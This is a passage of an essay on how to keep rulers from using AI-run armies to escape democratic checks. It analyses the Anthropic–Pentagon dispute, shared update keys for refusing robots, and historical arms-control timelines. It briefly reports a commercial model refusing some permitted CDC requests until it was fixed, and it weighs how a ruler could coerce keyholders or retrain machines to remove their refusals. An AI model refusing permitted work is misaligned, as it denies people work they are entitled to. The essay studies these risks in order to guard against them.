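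Judge Rita Lin described what followed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). On 9 January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. On 24 February he told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he had "many other vendors to choose from", and gave the company three days to agree. Otherwise he would label it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it.

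The Pentagon never rewrote Anthropic's terms, so Forethought's claim is literally true. Instead, the Pentagon dropped Anthropic, and it had no need to rewrite the next supplier's terms because Hegseth had already decided what they would be. Forethought hoped that a contract would give each side a veto, but the Pentagon could escape Anthropic's veto by changing suppliers. Hegseth also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which would have overridden the terms directly. He did not carry out the threat, so no court has decided whether he could.

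The terms were also weaker than they looked because they were purely contractual, which was undisputed according to the order. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. If the Pentagon had chosen to break the contract in secret, only its own staff would have known. During the window, a ruler could replace those staff with AI.

Forethought puts more trust in terms that the model itself enforces. Courts divided over the government's bans on Anthropic. Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and misused the statute behind the broad ban. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a narrower ban under a different statute by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain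 Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the question depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because Anthropic trains Claude not to do certain things, the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would make it refuse work the contract allowed.

Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), a briefing for contractors, explains that the majority found the model's training sufficient to justify the exclusion, even if the company could not change the model after delivery. This is a serious problem for safeguards built into machines, because a refusal trained into a model can be grounds for excluding its maker, while written terms bind only a government that chooses to honour them. Congress could probably remove those grounds by requiring the refusals, since delivering what the law requires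 could hardly count as sabotaging the Pentagon.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question of wide importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's injunction against the broader ban still stands.

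Forethought also predicts that other powerful parties would resist, and some did. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from technology trade associations, retired military leaders, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. None of this kept Claude in the Pentagon, but it may have made the government's victory harder. The Pentagon had until 30 September, seven months after the order, to finish removing Anthropic's products. A supplier's veto that takes that long to remove has some value in a week-long crisis.

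Anthropic could afford to refuse. It claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in a stock-market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026), a Romanian account drawing on Reuters and Al Jazeera. A robot maker whose only customer was the army would have found it much harder to refuse. Even with its money, Anthropic was relying on courts that the government still obeyed.

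### The dropped pledge to pause

A company can abandon its own promises much more easily. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. The version of its safety policy that took effect on 24 February 2026, the day Amodei met Hegseth, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change did not concern the Pentagon's use of Claude.

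No outsider had signed the pledge, so none could hold Anthropic to it. The disadvantage of pausing while competitors carried on was enough pressure to change it, even without a request from them. A pledge not to build a secret loyalty into a military robot would be easier to keep, but it would have the same weakness if keeping it ever became hard.

In the same week, Anthropic kept its two limits on military use despite serious consequences and loosened a limit on its own development. Both promises rested on the company's view of itself, which seems to have been enough to preserve only the first. Self-image is therefore hard to rely on, even when it is sincere.

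### Machines that go on refusing

Robots trained to refuse unlawful orders are the closest substitute for human enforcers who refuse them. Their one advantage over a written law is that they can enforce a rule themselves, even if the public can't. For example, robots that guard the capital could enforce the rule against closing parliament by refusing to help anybody close it.

A ruler who controls software updates could retrain robots that refuse his orders overnight, so the protection depends on who can change the machines. Suppose that nine people, chosen by different bodies, hold the keys to updates, and that five must agree. The ruler already controls two of them and needs three of the other seven. If each of the seven would give way to a bribe or a threat with probability 20%, independently, he has about a 15% chance of getting the three he needs. If that probability is 50%, his chance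 is about 77%.

Which figure is closer depends on whether the ruler can frighten the keyholders. He needs somebody to arrest them, and robots that still follow the old rules will not do it. While most of the force follows those rules, the keyholders are fairly safe, so the rules can last. But a ruler with a small private force of loyal machines, or with human police who will make a few arrests, can go after the keyholders, who are the weakest point in the safeguards.

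Machines that are hard to change are also hard to correct. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a mild version of this problem in 2025, when a commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. The fix would have taken longer if nine keyholders had needed to agree, and if robots resisted every change, nobody could have repaired a bad rule. A safeguard that outlasts its designers may also preserve their mistakes. Requiring several keys is a compromise between making safeguards too easy to remove and making mistakes too hard to fix, and nobody knows how many keys would be best.

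### Rival commanders

Madison's remedy for the weakness of "parchment barriers", in *Federalist No. 51*, was to set officials against each other so that ambition would "counteract ambition". For an automated army, that would mean giving armed machines to several commanders who don't answer to one another. No soldier would have to refuse an order, because even if each commander's machines obeyed him perfectly, the others' machines would keep him in check.

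After Chile's 1973 coup, the chiefs of the armed services ruled as a junta under the dictator Augusto Pinochet. Their 1980 constitution provided for a vote on whether he should stay in power, and he lost it on 5 October 1988. That night the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, told reporters that the opposition had won, and the other chiefs refused to give Pinochet the emergency powers he wanted. Robert Barros argues in *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* (2002) that the junta's rules bound its members because they protected each service from the others. The same officers had presided over the killing of thousands of people, so they were mainly guarding their own position.

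*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, 2008) suggests when such a balance holds. Suppose that three commanders have forces of 3, 4 and 5, and that the larger force always wins. Any two could destroy the third, but the weaker of the two would then face the stronger alone and lose. The weaker commander therefore refuses to join, and all three survive.

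If the strongest commander's force grows from 5 to just over 7, he can beat the other two together, and the balance is gone. If each unit is 10,000 robots and the others build nothing, he would need just over 20,000 more robots, which is about a year's output from factories that make 20,000 a year. If AGI raised production to 200,000 a year, he would need little more than five weeks. Dividing the existing robots therefore won't preserve the balance unless somebody also divides the factories or inspects them often enough to notice a buildup.

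### Courts and parliaments with their own AI

AI advisers could let judges and legislators follow a ruler's actions almost as fast as he takes them, but they would not make him obey. Forethought notes that courts already have less power than they appear to on paper. If a supreme court baselessly claimed the powers of the president and the legislature, the military would be unlikely to support it. A court that rules correctly also needs others to enforce its orders, and this leaves it vulnerable. In the United States, the marshals who enforce federal court orders work for the Justice Department, which answers to the president.

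Judges may also hesitate when the stakes are high. In April the appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's label while it considered Anthropic's case. According to the Clearinghouse, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering in military procurement during an armed conflict. A ruler planning a coup would therefore have reason to create an emergency.

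The Anthropic dispute also shows that courts must reject every legal ground a government has for an action in order to stop it. In early September the Pentagon official Emil Michael announced that the company was still a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. The label also rested on the other statute, which Lin's ruling did not touch, so he was not defying her. Suppose that courts would reject any given ground 80% of the time. If AI finds a ruler five independent grounds, he loses on all of them only about a third of the time. Better legal advice for judges does not fully offset this, because the ruler chooses the grounds.

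Courts could bind a ruler without relying on marshals if government systems carried out their rulings automatically. For example, payment software might refuse to spend money that the legislature had not approved, and robots might stop when a judge suspended an order. The rulings would bind the ruler only as long as the ruler could not take control of those systems. But if the machines obeyed judges in everything, the judges themselves could use them to stage a coup.

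### Foreign governments

Another country's army could remove a ruler even if no one in the ruler's own forces refused orders. Yahya Jammeh lost the Gambia's presidential election in December 2016 and would not leave. In January 2017 troops from a bloc of West African states crossed the border, and he went into exile within days. But the Gambia is tiny, and Senegal almost surrounds it. When officers overthrew the president of Niger in 2023, the same bloc threatened to invade but never did.

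Foreign partners can also hold a veto by agreement. Forethought mentions the Quebec Agreement of 1943, under which the United States and Britain cooperated on the atomic bomb, as a model for sharing decisions about AI. Each country promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent, and Britain gave its consent before Hiroshima. The veto lasted about as long as Britain was useful to the Americans. Britain had given it up by January 1948, when the Americans had the bombs and the factories and little reason to let an ally decide about them.

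The check could be weaker still for a country at the front of AI development. Forethought fears that rapid progress might give one state so much power over the rest that its leaders could dominate the world. No foreign army could then remove them. People in small countries whose rulers bought their robots abroad are best protected by their neighbours, because the supplier might be able to stop providing parts and updates.

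### Habit, and the next ruler

Some people with the power to rule alone have given it up. José Figueres won Costa Rica's civil war in 1948, governed through a junta for eighteen months, abolished the army and handed the presidency to the man who had won the disputed election. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* ranks institutional inertia as the most likely reason powerful AI might not end democracy. Its example is retired people, who neither work nor bear arms but have great influence in Western countries because the people who do work and bear arms want to avoid chaos.

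Habit may restrain one ruler but not a long line of them. If each has a 90% chance of respecting the limits on his office, the chance that ten in a row will do so is about 35%. At 99% it is about 90%. When enforcers were human, democracies had a second chance after a bad ruler, but a ruler with obedient robots might leave them none. Habit also depends on other people's expectations. Forethought thinks mature democracies seldom have coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A ruler surrounded by machines has no colleagues whose expectations he needs to meet.

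Fear of a successor gives rulers a more selfish reason to accept limits. Tom Ginsburg argues in *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) that politicians create strong courts as insurance when they expect to lose power. Similarly, a president who leaves office in four years should want robots that no president can turn on his predecessors. This is probably the best reason a leader will have to agree to safeguards during the window. It weakens as he comes to believe he never has to leave office, and Forethought thinks that people who seized power with AI could hold it indefinitely. He would still grow old, but he might leave machines to carry out his wishes after his death, so he would have no successor to fear.

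### Which safeguards are left

The difference between safeguards comes down to what a ruler has to do to get rid of them once human refusal has stopped mattering.

| Safeguard | What he would have to do | Does it last? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own policy or pledge | Wait for competition to wear it down, or threaten the company | No |
| Limits in a supplier's contract | Find another supplier | No, unless the law imposes the same limits on all of them |
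| A law or constitutional limit with nothing behind it | Ignore it | No |
| AI advisers for courts and legislatures | Ignore them or cut off their access | Not alone, though they can warn others who can act |
| A cap on armed robots | Build more | Only while factories are slow and inspectors can get in |
| Human approval of each use of force | Choose loyal approvers or change the software | Only if others choose the approvers and control the software |
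| Machines that refuse, with updates controlled by his office | Retrain them | No |
| Machines that refuse, with update keys held by several independent bodies | Win over or coerce most of the keyholders | Probably, if most of the force follows the same rules |
| Armed machines under several independent commanders | Outbuild the others or buy them off | While their forces stay roughly equal, and for the commanders more than for the public |

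The safeguards most likely to last are those that leave the ruler dependent on other people, such as keyholders or rival generals, even if soldiers are no longer needed. They have to be in place while human enforcers still matter, because a ruler who already commands most of the machines would have no reason to share control of them. Laws and contracts adopted during the window can still help by requiring armies to buy machines with divided control.

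Even those safeguards last only as long as the robots that carry them. Suppose robots last five years, so the army replaces a fifth of them each year. If the ruler can choose whom the replacements obey, he will command a majority after about two and a half years, without retraining any old robots or obtaining any keys. The bodies that share the keys to the first robots therefore need a say in the purchase of every later one.

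## How long institutions take to build, against how long the window may last

The safeguards most likely to outlast human enforcers, such as update keys shared among several independent bodies, have to be working before machines do most of the enforcing. No country has built such a system, so nobody knows how long it would take. But governments have built other institutions to restrain armies, states and companies, and how long those took gives a rough idea.

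### Eight timetables

| Institution | First serious proposal | Adopted | Working enforcement | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | December 1961 | June 1968 | March 1970 | 8 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | September 1992 | April 1997 | About 17 years |
| Ottawa landmine treaty | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 | 2 years 5 months |
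| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | 1983 | September 1987 | July 1989 | About 6 years |
| US 26th Amendment (voting at 18) | October 1942 | July 1971 | July 1971 | 29 years |
| Civilian control of Spain's army | November 1975 | December 1978 | January 1984 | 8 years |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months |
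| Illinois frontier AI law, yearly audits | May 2026 | July 2026 | January 2028 | 1 year 8 months |

Enforcement here means only that the main duties had begun to apply. This is a generous test, because Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 but hid a weapons programme from inspectors until 1991, and the Ottawa treaty has no permanent inspectors.

The starting dates are also debatable. The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* records an Irish proposal at the United Nations in October 1958, three years before the General Assembly unanimously called for negotiations. Counting from that proposal, the NPT took more than 11 years.

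The choice of starting date matters most for the 26th Amendment. Jennings Randolph, a congressman from West Virginia, first proposed it in 1942. People cite it as proof that a constitution can change in 100 days, but they count from 23 March 1971, when Congress passed it, to 1 July, when the last state needed ratified it.

Illinois also passed its AI law quickly, but the audits it requires start much later. Digital Policy Alert traces Senate Bill 315 back to January 2025, but it was then a predatory lending bill. Legislators announced the AI text on 13 May 2026, and the Senate passed it eight days later by 52 votes to 5, according to Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July, 54 days after the announcement. Companies then got 18 months before the audits begin.

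Spain's case is closest to the problem of keeping an army under lawful control. When Francisco Franco died in November 1975, the army's officers had served a dictatorship for decades. Spain merged the three service ministries into one in 1977 and wrote a constitution in 1978. In February 1981 about 200 civil guards stormed parliament and held its members overnight. The coup failed, and a law of January 1984 put the prime minister and defence minister clearly in charge of the forces. The reform took about eight years, and Spain was exposed to a coup for most of that time. The 1981 attempt might well have ended the reform.

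The table is too optimistic because all eight of its institutions were eventually built. Talks on autonomous weapons have run for more than ten years without producing a legal instrument. Congress sent the Equal Rights Amendment to the states in March 1972, a year after the amendment lowering the voting age, but it was still three states short of ratification when its deadline ran out in 1982.

### What separates the fast cases from the slow

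Illinois saved time mainly by using text that others had written. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* explains that the state's law follows California's of September 2025 and New York's of that December. California had needed two attempts, because its governor vetoed a broader bill in 2024. The Illinois audits will have taken nearly four years to arrive, counting from the introduction of that bill.

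The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention had nothing comparable to copy. They had to work out how foreign inspectors could check civilian factories, and the Federation of American Scientists' *CWC timeline* lists trial inspections that governments ran on their own chemical industries during the negotiations. After the convention was signed in January 1993, a preparatory commission still had to write detailed inspection procedures, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*.

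It also helps if few parties have to agree. Illinois needed only its two legislative chambers and its governor. In 1996 the members of the convention that now hosts the autonomous weapons talks agreed only to restrict landmines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a ban in a separate treaty. Without the countries that objected, they had a text within a year. The United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving because they feared Russia. A treaty on police robots could be just as quick if it left out the governments most likely to turn robots on their own people, but it would not protect the people living under those governments.

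A recent shock can speed up a treaty if the text is nearly ready. EBSCO's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Goes into Effect* credits the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 with pushing the superpowers towards both a ban on most nuclear tests and the NPT. The test ban came ten months after the crisis, because diplomats had been negotiating one since 1958 and it left out underground tests, which were hard to verify from abroad. Governments did not adopt the NPT until June 1968, almost five years after the test ban.

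Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in May 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 28 months later. Governments had already been arguing over limits on the responsible chemicals for several years before the report.

Low compliance costs may matter as much as any of these factors. Late in 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled that Congress could lower the voting age for federal elections but not for state ones. Most states would then have had to pay to keep two lists of voters, so ratifying the 26th Amendment was cheaper than refusing. In Illinois, OpenAI and Anthropic both supported an AI accountability bill, and CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that it passed the House 110 to 0. Amendments had moved its start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

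The EU AI Act allows a cleaner comparison, because it contains both duties that need little preparation and duties that need a lot. Its first bans, including one on scoring citizens by their behaviour, took effect in February 2025, under four years after the Commission proposed the Act. Companies can comply with a ban by not doing what it prohibits, but the duties for high-risk systems, which include many used by police, border guards and courts, require technical standards and national authorities to check compliance. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives delays in both as the reason for moving the start from August 2026 to December 2027 for those systems, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts and medical devices.

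These four explanations come from looking back at eight hand-picked cases, so they are plausible but untested. They give a mixed forecast for shared update keys. One country could act alone, which keeps the number of parties small. But there is no existing text to copy, and no coup using robots has pushed anyone to act quickly. Compliance would be cheap only while the army had few robots.

A law passed quickly may also fail to cover the right danger. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors check whether a large developer follows the law, including its own published safety framework. The act does not require them to look for a hidden loyalty, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The EU AI Act exempts AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes. Legislators could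 extend either law to cover robots that enforce orders, but the armed forces would resist more than the AI companies did.

### The lead-time rule

If a safeguard takes D years to build and the window between AGI and robotic enforcement lasts L years, work must begin at least D − L years before AGI. If D is less than L, work can begin as late as L − D years after AGI.

If a safeguard takes eight years to build, as the NPT and Spain's reform did, and the window lasts three years, work must begin five years before AGI. If it takes two years, a little longer than the Illinois audits took, and the window lasts one year, work must begin one year before AGI.

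Suppose, purely for illustration, that AGI arrives at the end of 2032. The eight-year safeguard then has to start by the end of 2027 if the window lasts three years. If the window lasts only one year, the deadline was the end of 2025 and governments have already missed it. Forecasts of the lag run from months to a decade or more, so the deadline moves a great deal:

| Length of the window | An 8-year safeguard must start | A 2-year safeguard must start |
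|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7½ years before AGI | 1½ years before AGI |
| 1 year | 7 years before | 1 year before |
| 3 years | 5 years before | 1 year after |
| 10 years | 2 years after | 8 years after |

Planning for the window's average length would be a mistake. Suppose the window is equally likely to last one, three or eight years, which averages four. A government that planned for the average would start an eight-year safeguard four years before AGI, and would have a one-in-three chance of finishing before the window closed. Starting five years before AGI would raise the chance to two in three, and starting seven years before would guarantee finishing in time. The same government might start a two-year safeguard two years after AGI, again with a one-in-three chance, when starting a year before AGI would have guaranteed finishing in time.

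How early to start depends on how much effort an early start wastes and how much it worsens the drafting. Starting five years early instead of four adds a third to the chance of success, so it is worthwhile if the drawbacks of the extra year amount to less than a third of the safeguard's value. Starting seven years early instead of five adds another third but takes two more years, so the drawbacks of each year must average less than a sixth of that value. Most safeguards against a permanent dictatorship would easily pass both tests, though a rule that might cripple an army in wartime might not.

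A delay in building a safeguard does as much damage as an equal cut in the window. Less than a week before the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk police and border systems were due to apply, the EU postponed them by 16 months, which is longer than a one-year window. The new dates are fixed, and The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect a further extension. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the postponement only gives the EU more time. If she is right, the same dispute could return before the duties take effect in December 2027.

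The Act's duties also take longer to reach existing systems. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, and further units of the same model can be sold under the same exemption. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring their older systems into compliance. Under a rule like this, a police force could buy robots a month before the duties took effect and keep using them, unmodified, for years.

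The proposals for the window would take very different amounts of time. A clause in government contracts can take months or less, since Hegseth ordered the opposite kind of clause into every Pentagon AI contract with one memorandum. An audit law takes perhaps two years, if auditors know how to find what they are looking for. Reforming who commands an automated army would probably take closer to Spain's eight years, and a treaty that includes the main military powers could take longer. With a three-year window, governments could leave the contract clause until after AGI but would have to start on command reform and treaties well before. A government that starts nothing until the window opens may have time only for the quick measures, which are also easy to reverse.

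### Could AI speed up the work?

AGI could do much of the work of a legal department, a standards committee and an inspectorate. If it shortened D as much as it shortened the time needed to make robots, the historical timetables would be too pessimistic.

Drafting is the easiest part to speed up. Late standards were one reason the EU missed its date, and AI could write them much faster than committees that meet every few weeks. It could also give small countries the legal help they lacked in Geneva. AI could also help with verification. The Illinois law already requires developers to publish some summaries in a machine-readable format, so that outsiders can check their claims more easily. An AI inspector could read every factory record and satellite image, while human inspectors sample a few.

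But the AI doing the inspections would also have to be checked. If one country supplied the AI that inspected both sides' robots, the other would rightly suspect that it secretly favored its supplier. Each side could bring its own AI, but the negotiators would then have to settle what happens when the two disagree.

Drafting also seldom caused the delay in the slow cases. Negotiations on chemical weapons began in 1980, as Peace Magazine's *The Chemical Weapons Ban* recounts, and the United States put forward a complete draft treaty in 1984. The Federation's timeline shows the talks speeding up in 1990, when the American and Soviet foreign ministers agreed on a plan to accelerate them and their presidents signed a deal to destroy most of their countries' stocks. The Cold War was ending, and each government had become more willing to admit the other's inspectors. A better draft in 1984 would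 probably not have brought agreement much sooner.

Ratification took another four years. The convention could take effect only 180 days after 65 countries had ratified it. Negotiators can require fewer ratifications and a shorter wait, but each parliament still has to find time to debate and approve the treaty.

Elections come on fixed dates too. The United States elects a Congress every two years, so a one-year window has only an even chance of containing a federal election. After the November 2026 elections, more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction, an incentive that better AI would not change.

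Legislatures can also use up the window by blocking one another's laws. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House, would bar states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). One of its two sponsors now wants stricter state laws to survive. Congress could therefore end the Illinois audits, or protect them nationally, before the first auditor starts work. Another federal proposal would freeze state laws for three years, which could be the entire window. At a panel in December, a Republican state legislator from Utah objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI," as reported in Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

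Trust takes the longest to build, and no one has found a way to speed it up. Spanish officers learned over several years that elected governments would not disband the army or put them on trial for serving Franco, and politicians learned which officers would obey. Both sides draw on that experience in a crisis such as the 1981 coup attempt. Keyholders for an army's software would need some experience of this kind too, because generals will not hand over control of their weapons to people who have never had to use such control responsibly.

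How much AGI can speed up the work depends on the order of the steps. Suppose an institution takes eight years to build, with four years of drafting and technical work followed by four years of elections, ratification and building trust, which move at human pace. If the window lasts three years, the second stage must start a year before AGI arrives, and the drafting must be finished by then. Work must therefore begin five years before AGI. An AGI that drafted ten times as fast would cut the total to 4.4 years only if it were available from the start. Weaker AI tools could speed up the drafting before then, though by less than ten times.

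If only two of the eight years are human-paced, the other six shrink to about seven months and the job fits in the window, even if nobody starts until AGI arrives. This depends on the window lasting three years. If AGI also speeds up the robot factories and the window lasts only one year, the two human-paced years no longer fit. The drafting then has to finish a year before AGI, so the job has to start seven years before AGI.

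Governments could get round this by doing the politics first. In the half-and-half example, a parliament could spend four years agreeing on a short law that sets up the keyholders, who chooses them and when the duty starts, and AGI could then write the technical details in about five months. Work would have to begin only about a year and five months before AGI. The Montreal Protocol did something similar. Its members could vote to deepen the cuts on chemicals it already covered without ratifying a new treaty, and they did so in 1990. The EU also passed its Act before the standards existed, but the standards came late, a kind of delay AGI might prevent. However, legislators would vote for rules they had not seen, and would have to trust whoever ran the AI that wrote them.

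## How earlier warning periods before powerful technologies were used

A parliament that decided before AGI who would hold the update keys for military robots would be acting on a forecast, as governments and scientists have had to do with earlier dangerous technologies. Four well-documented cases are bombing from the air, nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different species) and lasers built to blind soldiers. In each case, somebody described the danger before anyone had used the technology on a large scale. DNA researchers and the makers of blinding lasers came under lasting rules, but no rule stopped the first air raids or the first atomic bombs.

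How well earlier warning periods were used depended partly on who saw the danger and who could act on it. It also depended on how much those people wanted the technology, whether others could detect breaches of the rules limiting it, and whether those rules survived their first real test.

### Bombing from the air, 1899–1914

In December 1898 the Russian government proposed that a peace conference at The Hague discuss a ban on dropping explosives from balloons. Armies had used balloons on a small scale, and people speculated widely about air war. On 29 July 1899, more than four years before the Wright brothers flew an aeroplane, the conference adopted a ban that also covered "other new methods of a similar nature". William Crozier, an American officer, persuaded the delegates to limit the ban to five years, arguing that accurate aircraft might one day shorten battles and save lives.

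The Dutch government's treaty database lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia among the states that ratified the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, which banned bombing from the air. Britain did not join. The ban ran from 4 September 1900 to 4 September 1905, covering all but the last day of the Russo-Japanese War. Neither side bombed the other from the air, but neither had an aircraft that could have done much damage, so they lost nothing by observing the ban.

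By the second Hague conference, in 1907, airships could carry a useful load. According to the legal database lagen.nu's note on the treaty, *Hague Declaration (XIV) on Explosives from Balloons* (1907), progress in flight had made the great powers more cautious about renewing the ban. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia had all ratified the first version, but none ratified the second. Britain did the opposite, joining the United States in ratifying the second version, probably because aircraft were the one weapon that could get past its navy.

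The 1907 Hague Peace Conference renewed a ban on bombing from the air, to last until a third conference. Italy did not accept the renewal, so it broke no promise when the Italian pilot Giulio Gavotti dropped small bombs on Ottoman camps in Libya on 1 November 1911. German airships bombed Liège in August 1914. Britain had signed the declaration, but it bound its members only in wars among themselves, and Germany had not joined. The third conference never met, so the ban is formally still in force.

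The delegates of 1899 foresaw the danger, but they made the mistake of giving their ban an expiry date, so every government had to decide again just as aircraft were becoming useful. A permanent ban would have forced Germany or France to withdraw from it in public. They might have done so, but withdrawing is harder than letting a promise lapse. If people doubt that they have found the right safeguard against a coup, they can keep it in force until a legislature votes to change it. This would allow corrections, as an expiry date does, without letting a ruler end the safeguard by doing nothing.

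### Nuclear weapons, 1933–1946

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in the autumn of 1933, usually dated to 12 September, though historians dispute the day. He reasoned that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it would release energy at a rapidly growing rate. He applied for a British patent in June 1934 and asked for it to be kept secret. The War Office refused, but the Admiralty accepted the patent in 1936, after he told it that the process could lead to bombs thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones.

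The historian Alex Wellerstein concludes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that the patent described neither a bomb nor really a reactor, and that people at the time had good reason to ignore it. The patent depended on particles that nobody had observed, such as pairs of neutrons stuck together, and it named no element that would work. One of his readers objects that such particles were respectable speculation in 1934. Even so, the Admiralty could only file the warning, because nobody yet knew what to control.

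In December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in Berlin. Leo Szilard then asked other physicists to stop publishing results that could help Germany build a bomb, and many agreed. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, in Paris, refused to hold back a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. Katja Grace, who investigated the episode for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concluded that his paper led several powers to start weapons programmes (MIRI, *New report*, 2015). Szilard's campaign probably slowed the German project a little, but the Germans fell far behind for other reasons.

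Secrecy of this kind fails if one participant refuses. If 20 research groups each had a 95% chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be about 36%.

In June 1945 Szilard joined six other scientists from the bomb project's Chicago laboratory on a committee under the physicist James Franck. In the *Franck Report* (1945) they told the secretary of war that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. They warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make it hard for anyone to trust an American proposal to abolish the weapon, and suggested demonstrating the bomb to representatives of other nations first, in a desert or on a barren island. They also outlined how an international board could ration uranium ore, and insisted that "no paper agreement can be sufficient" without real controls.

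Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. Four days later the Scientific Panel, a group of leading physicists, gave its advice in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1945). The panel saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use", and added that scientists had no special competence in the political problems the bomb raised. On 21 June the committee advising President Truman reaffirmed that the United States should use the bomb. The United States bombed Hiroshima eight weeks after the date on Franck's report.

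Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed wartime research, told the government in September 1944 that the American lead would last three or four years at most. They too recommended an international agreement. But the people who could act were fighting a war, and they saw the bomb as a way to end it.

A US government committee reported in March 1946 that inspectors alone could never make a ban on atomic weapons safe, and proposed international control over the raw materials as well. Bernard Baruch presented a revised US plan to the United Nations on 14 June. According to OSTI, the US energy department's technical information office, the committee had left out penalties to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch added penalties and insisted that no country could veto them.

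The two sides disagreed most about who should give something up first. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on possessing, making and using the weapons, with existing bombs destroyed before the controls existed. On 30 December 1946, the UN's atomic energy commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a newspaper account in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The Soviet Union could block the plan in the Security Council, so it never took effect.

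Meanwhile, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the Soviet Union was secretly building its own bomb with information its spies had taken from the American project. It tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima and about when Franck's committee and Bush and Conant had expected a rival to catch up. Their accurate forecast did not lead either government to give up the bomb.

### Recombinant DNA, 1973–1976

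In the summer of 1973, biologists at a conference in New Hampshire heard that colleagues could now join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. Some worried that a laboratory might accidentally make a germ that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. The attendees voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risk. In April 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, met a small group of colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and they decided to ask every laboratory to stop the riskiest work.

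Their letter appeared in *Science* on 26 July 1974. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, it covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* finds that everybody observed the moratorium, which it calls the first in the history of science. In February 1975 about 150 scientists, with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could restart under safety precautions. The US National Institutes of Health turned their recommendations into guidelines in 1976.

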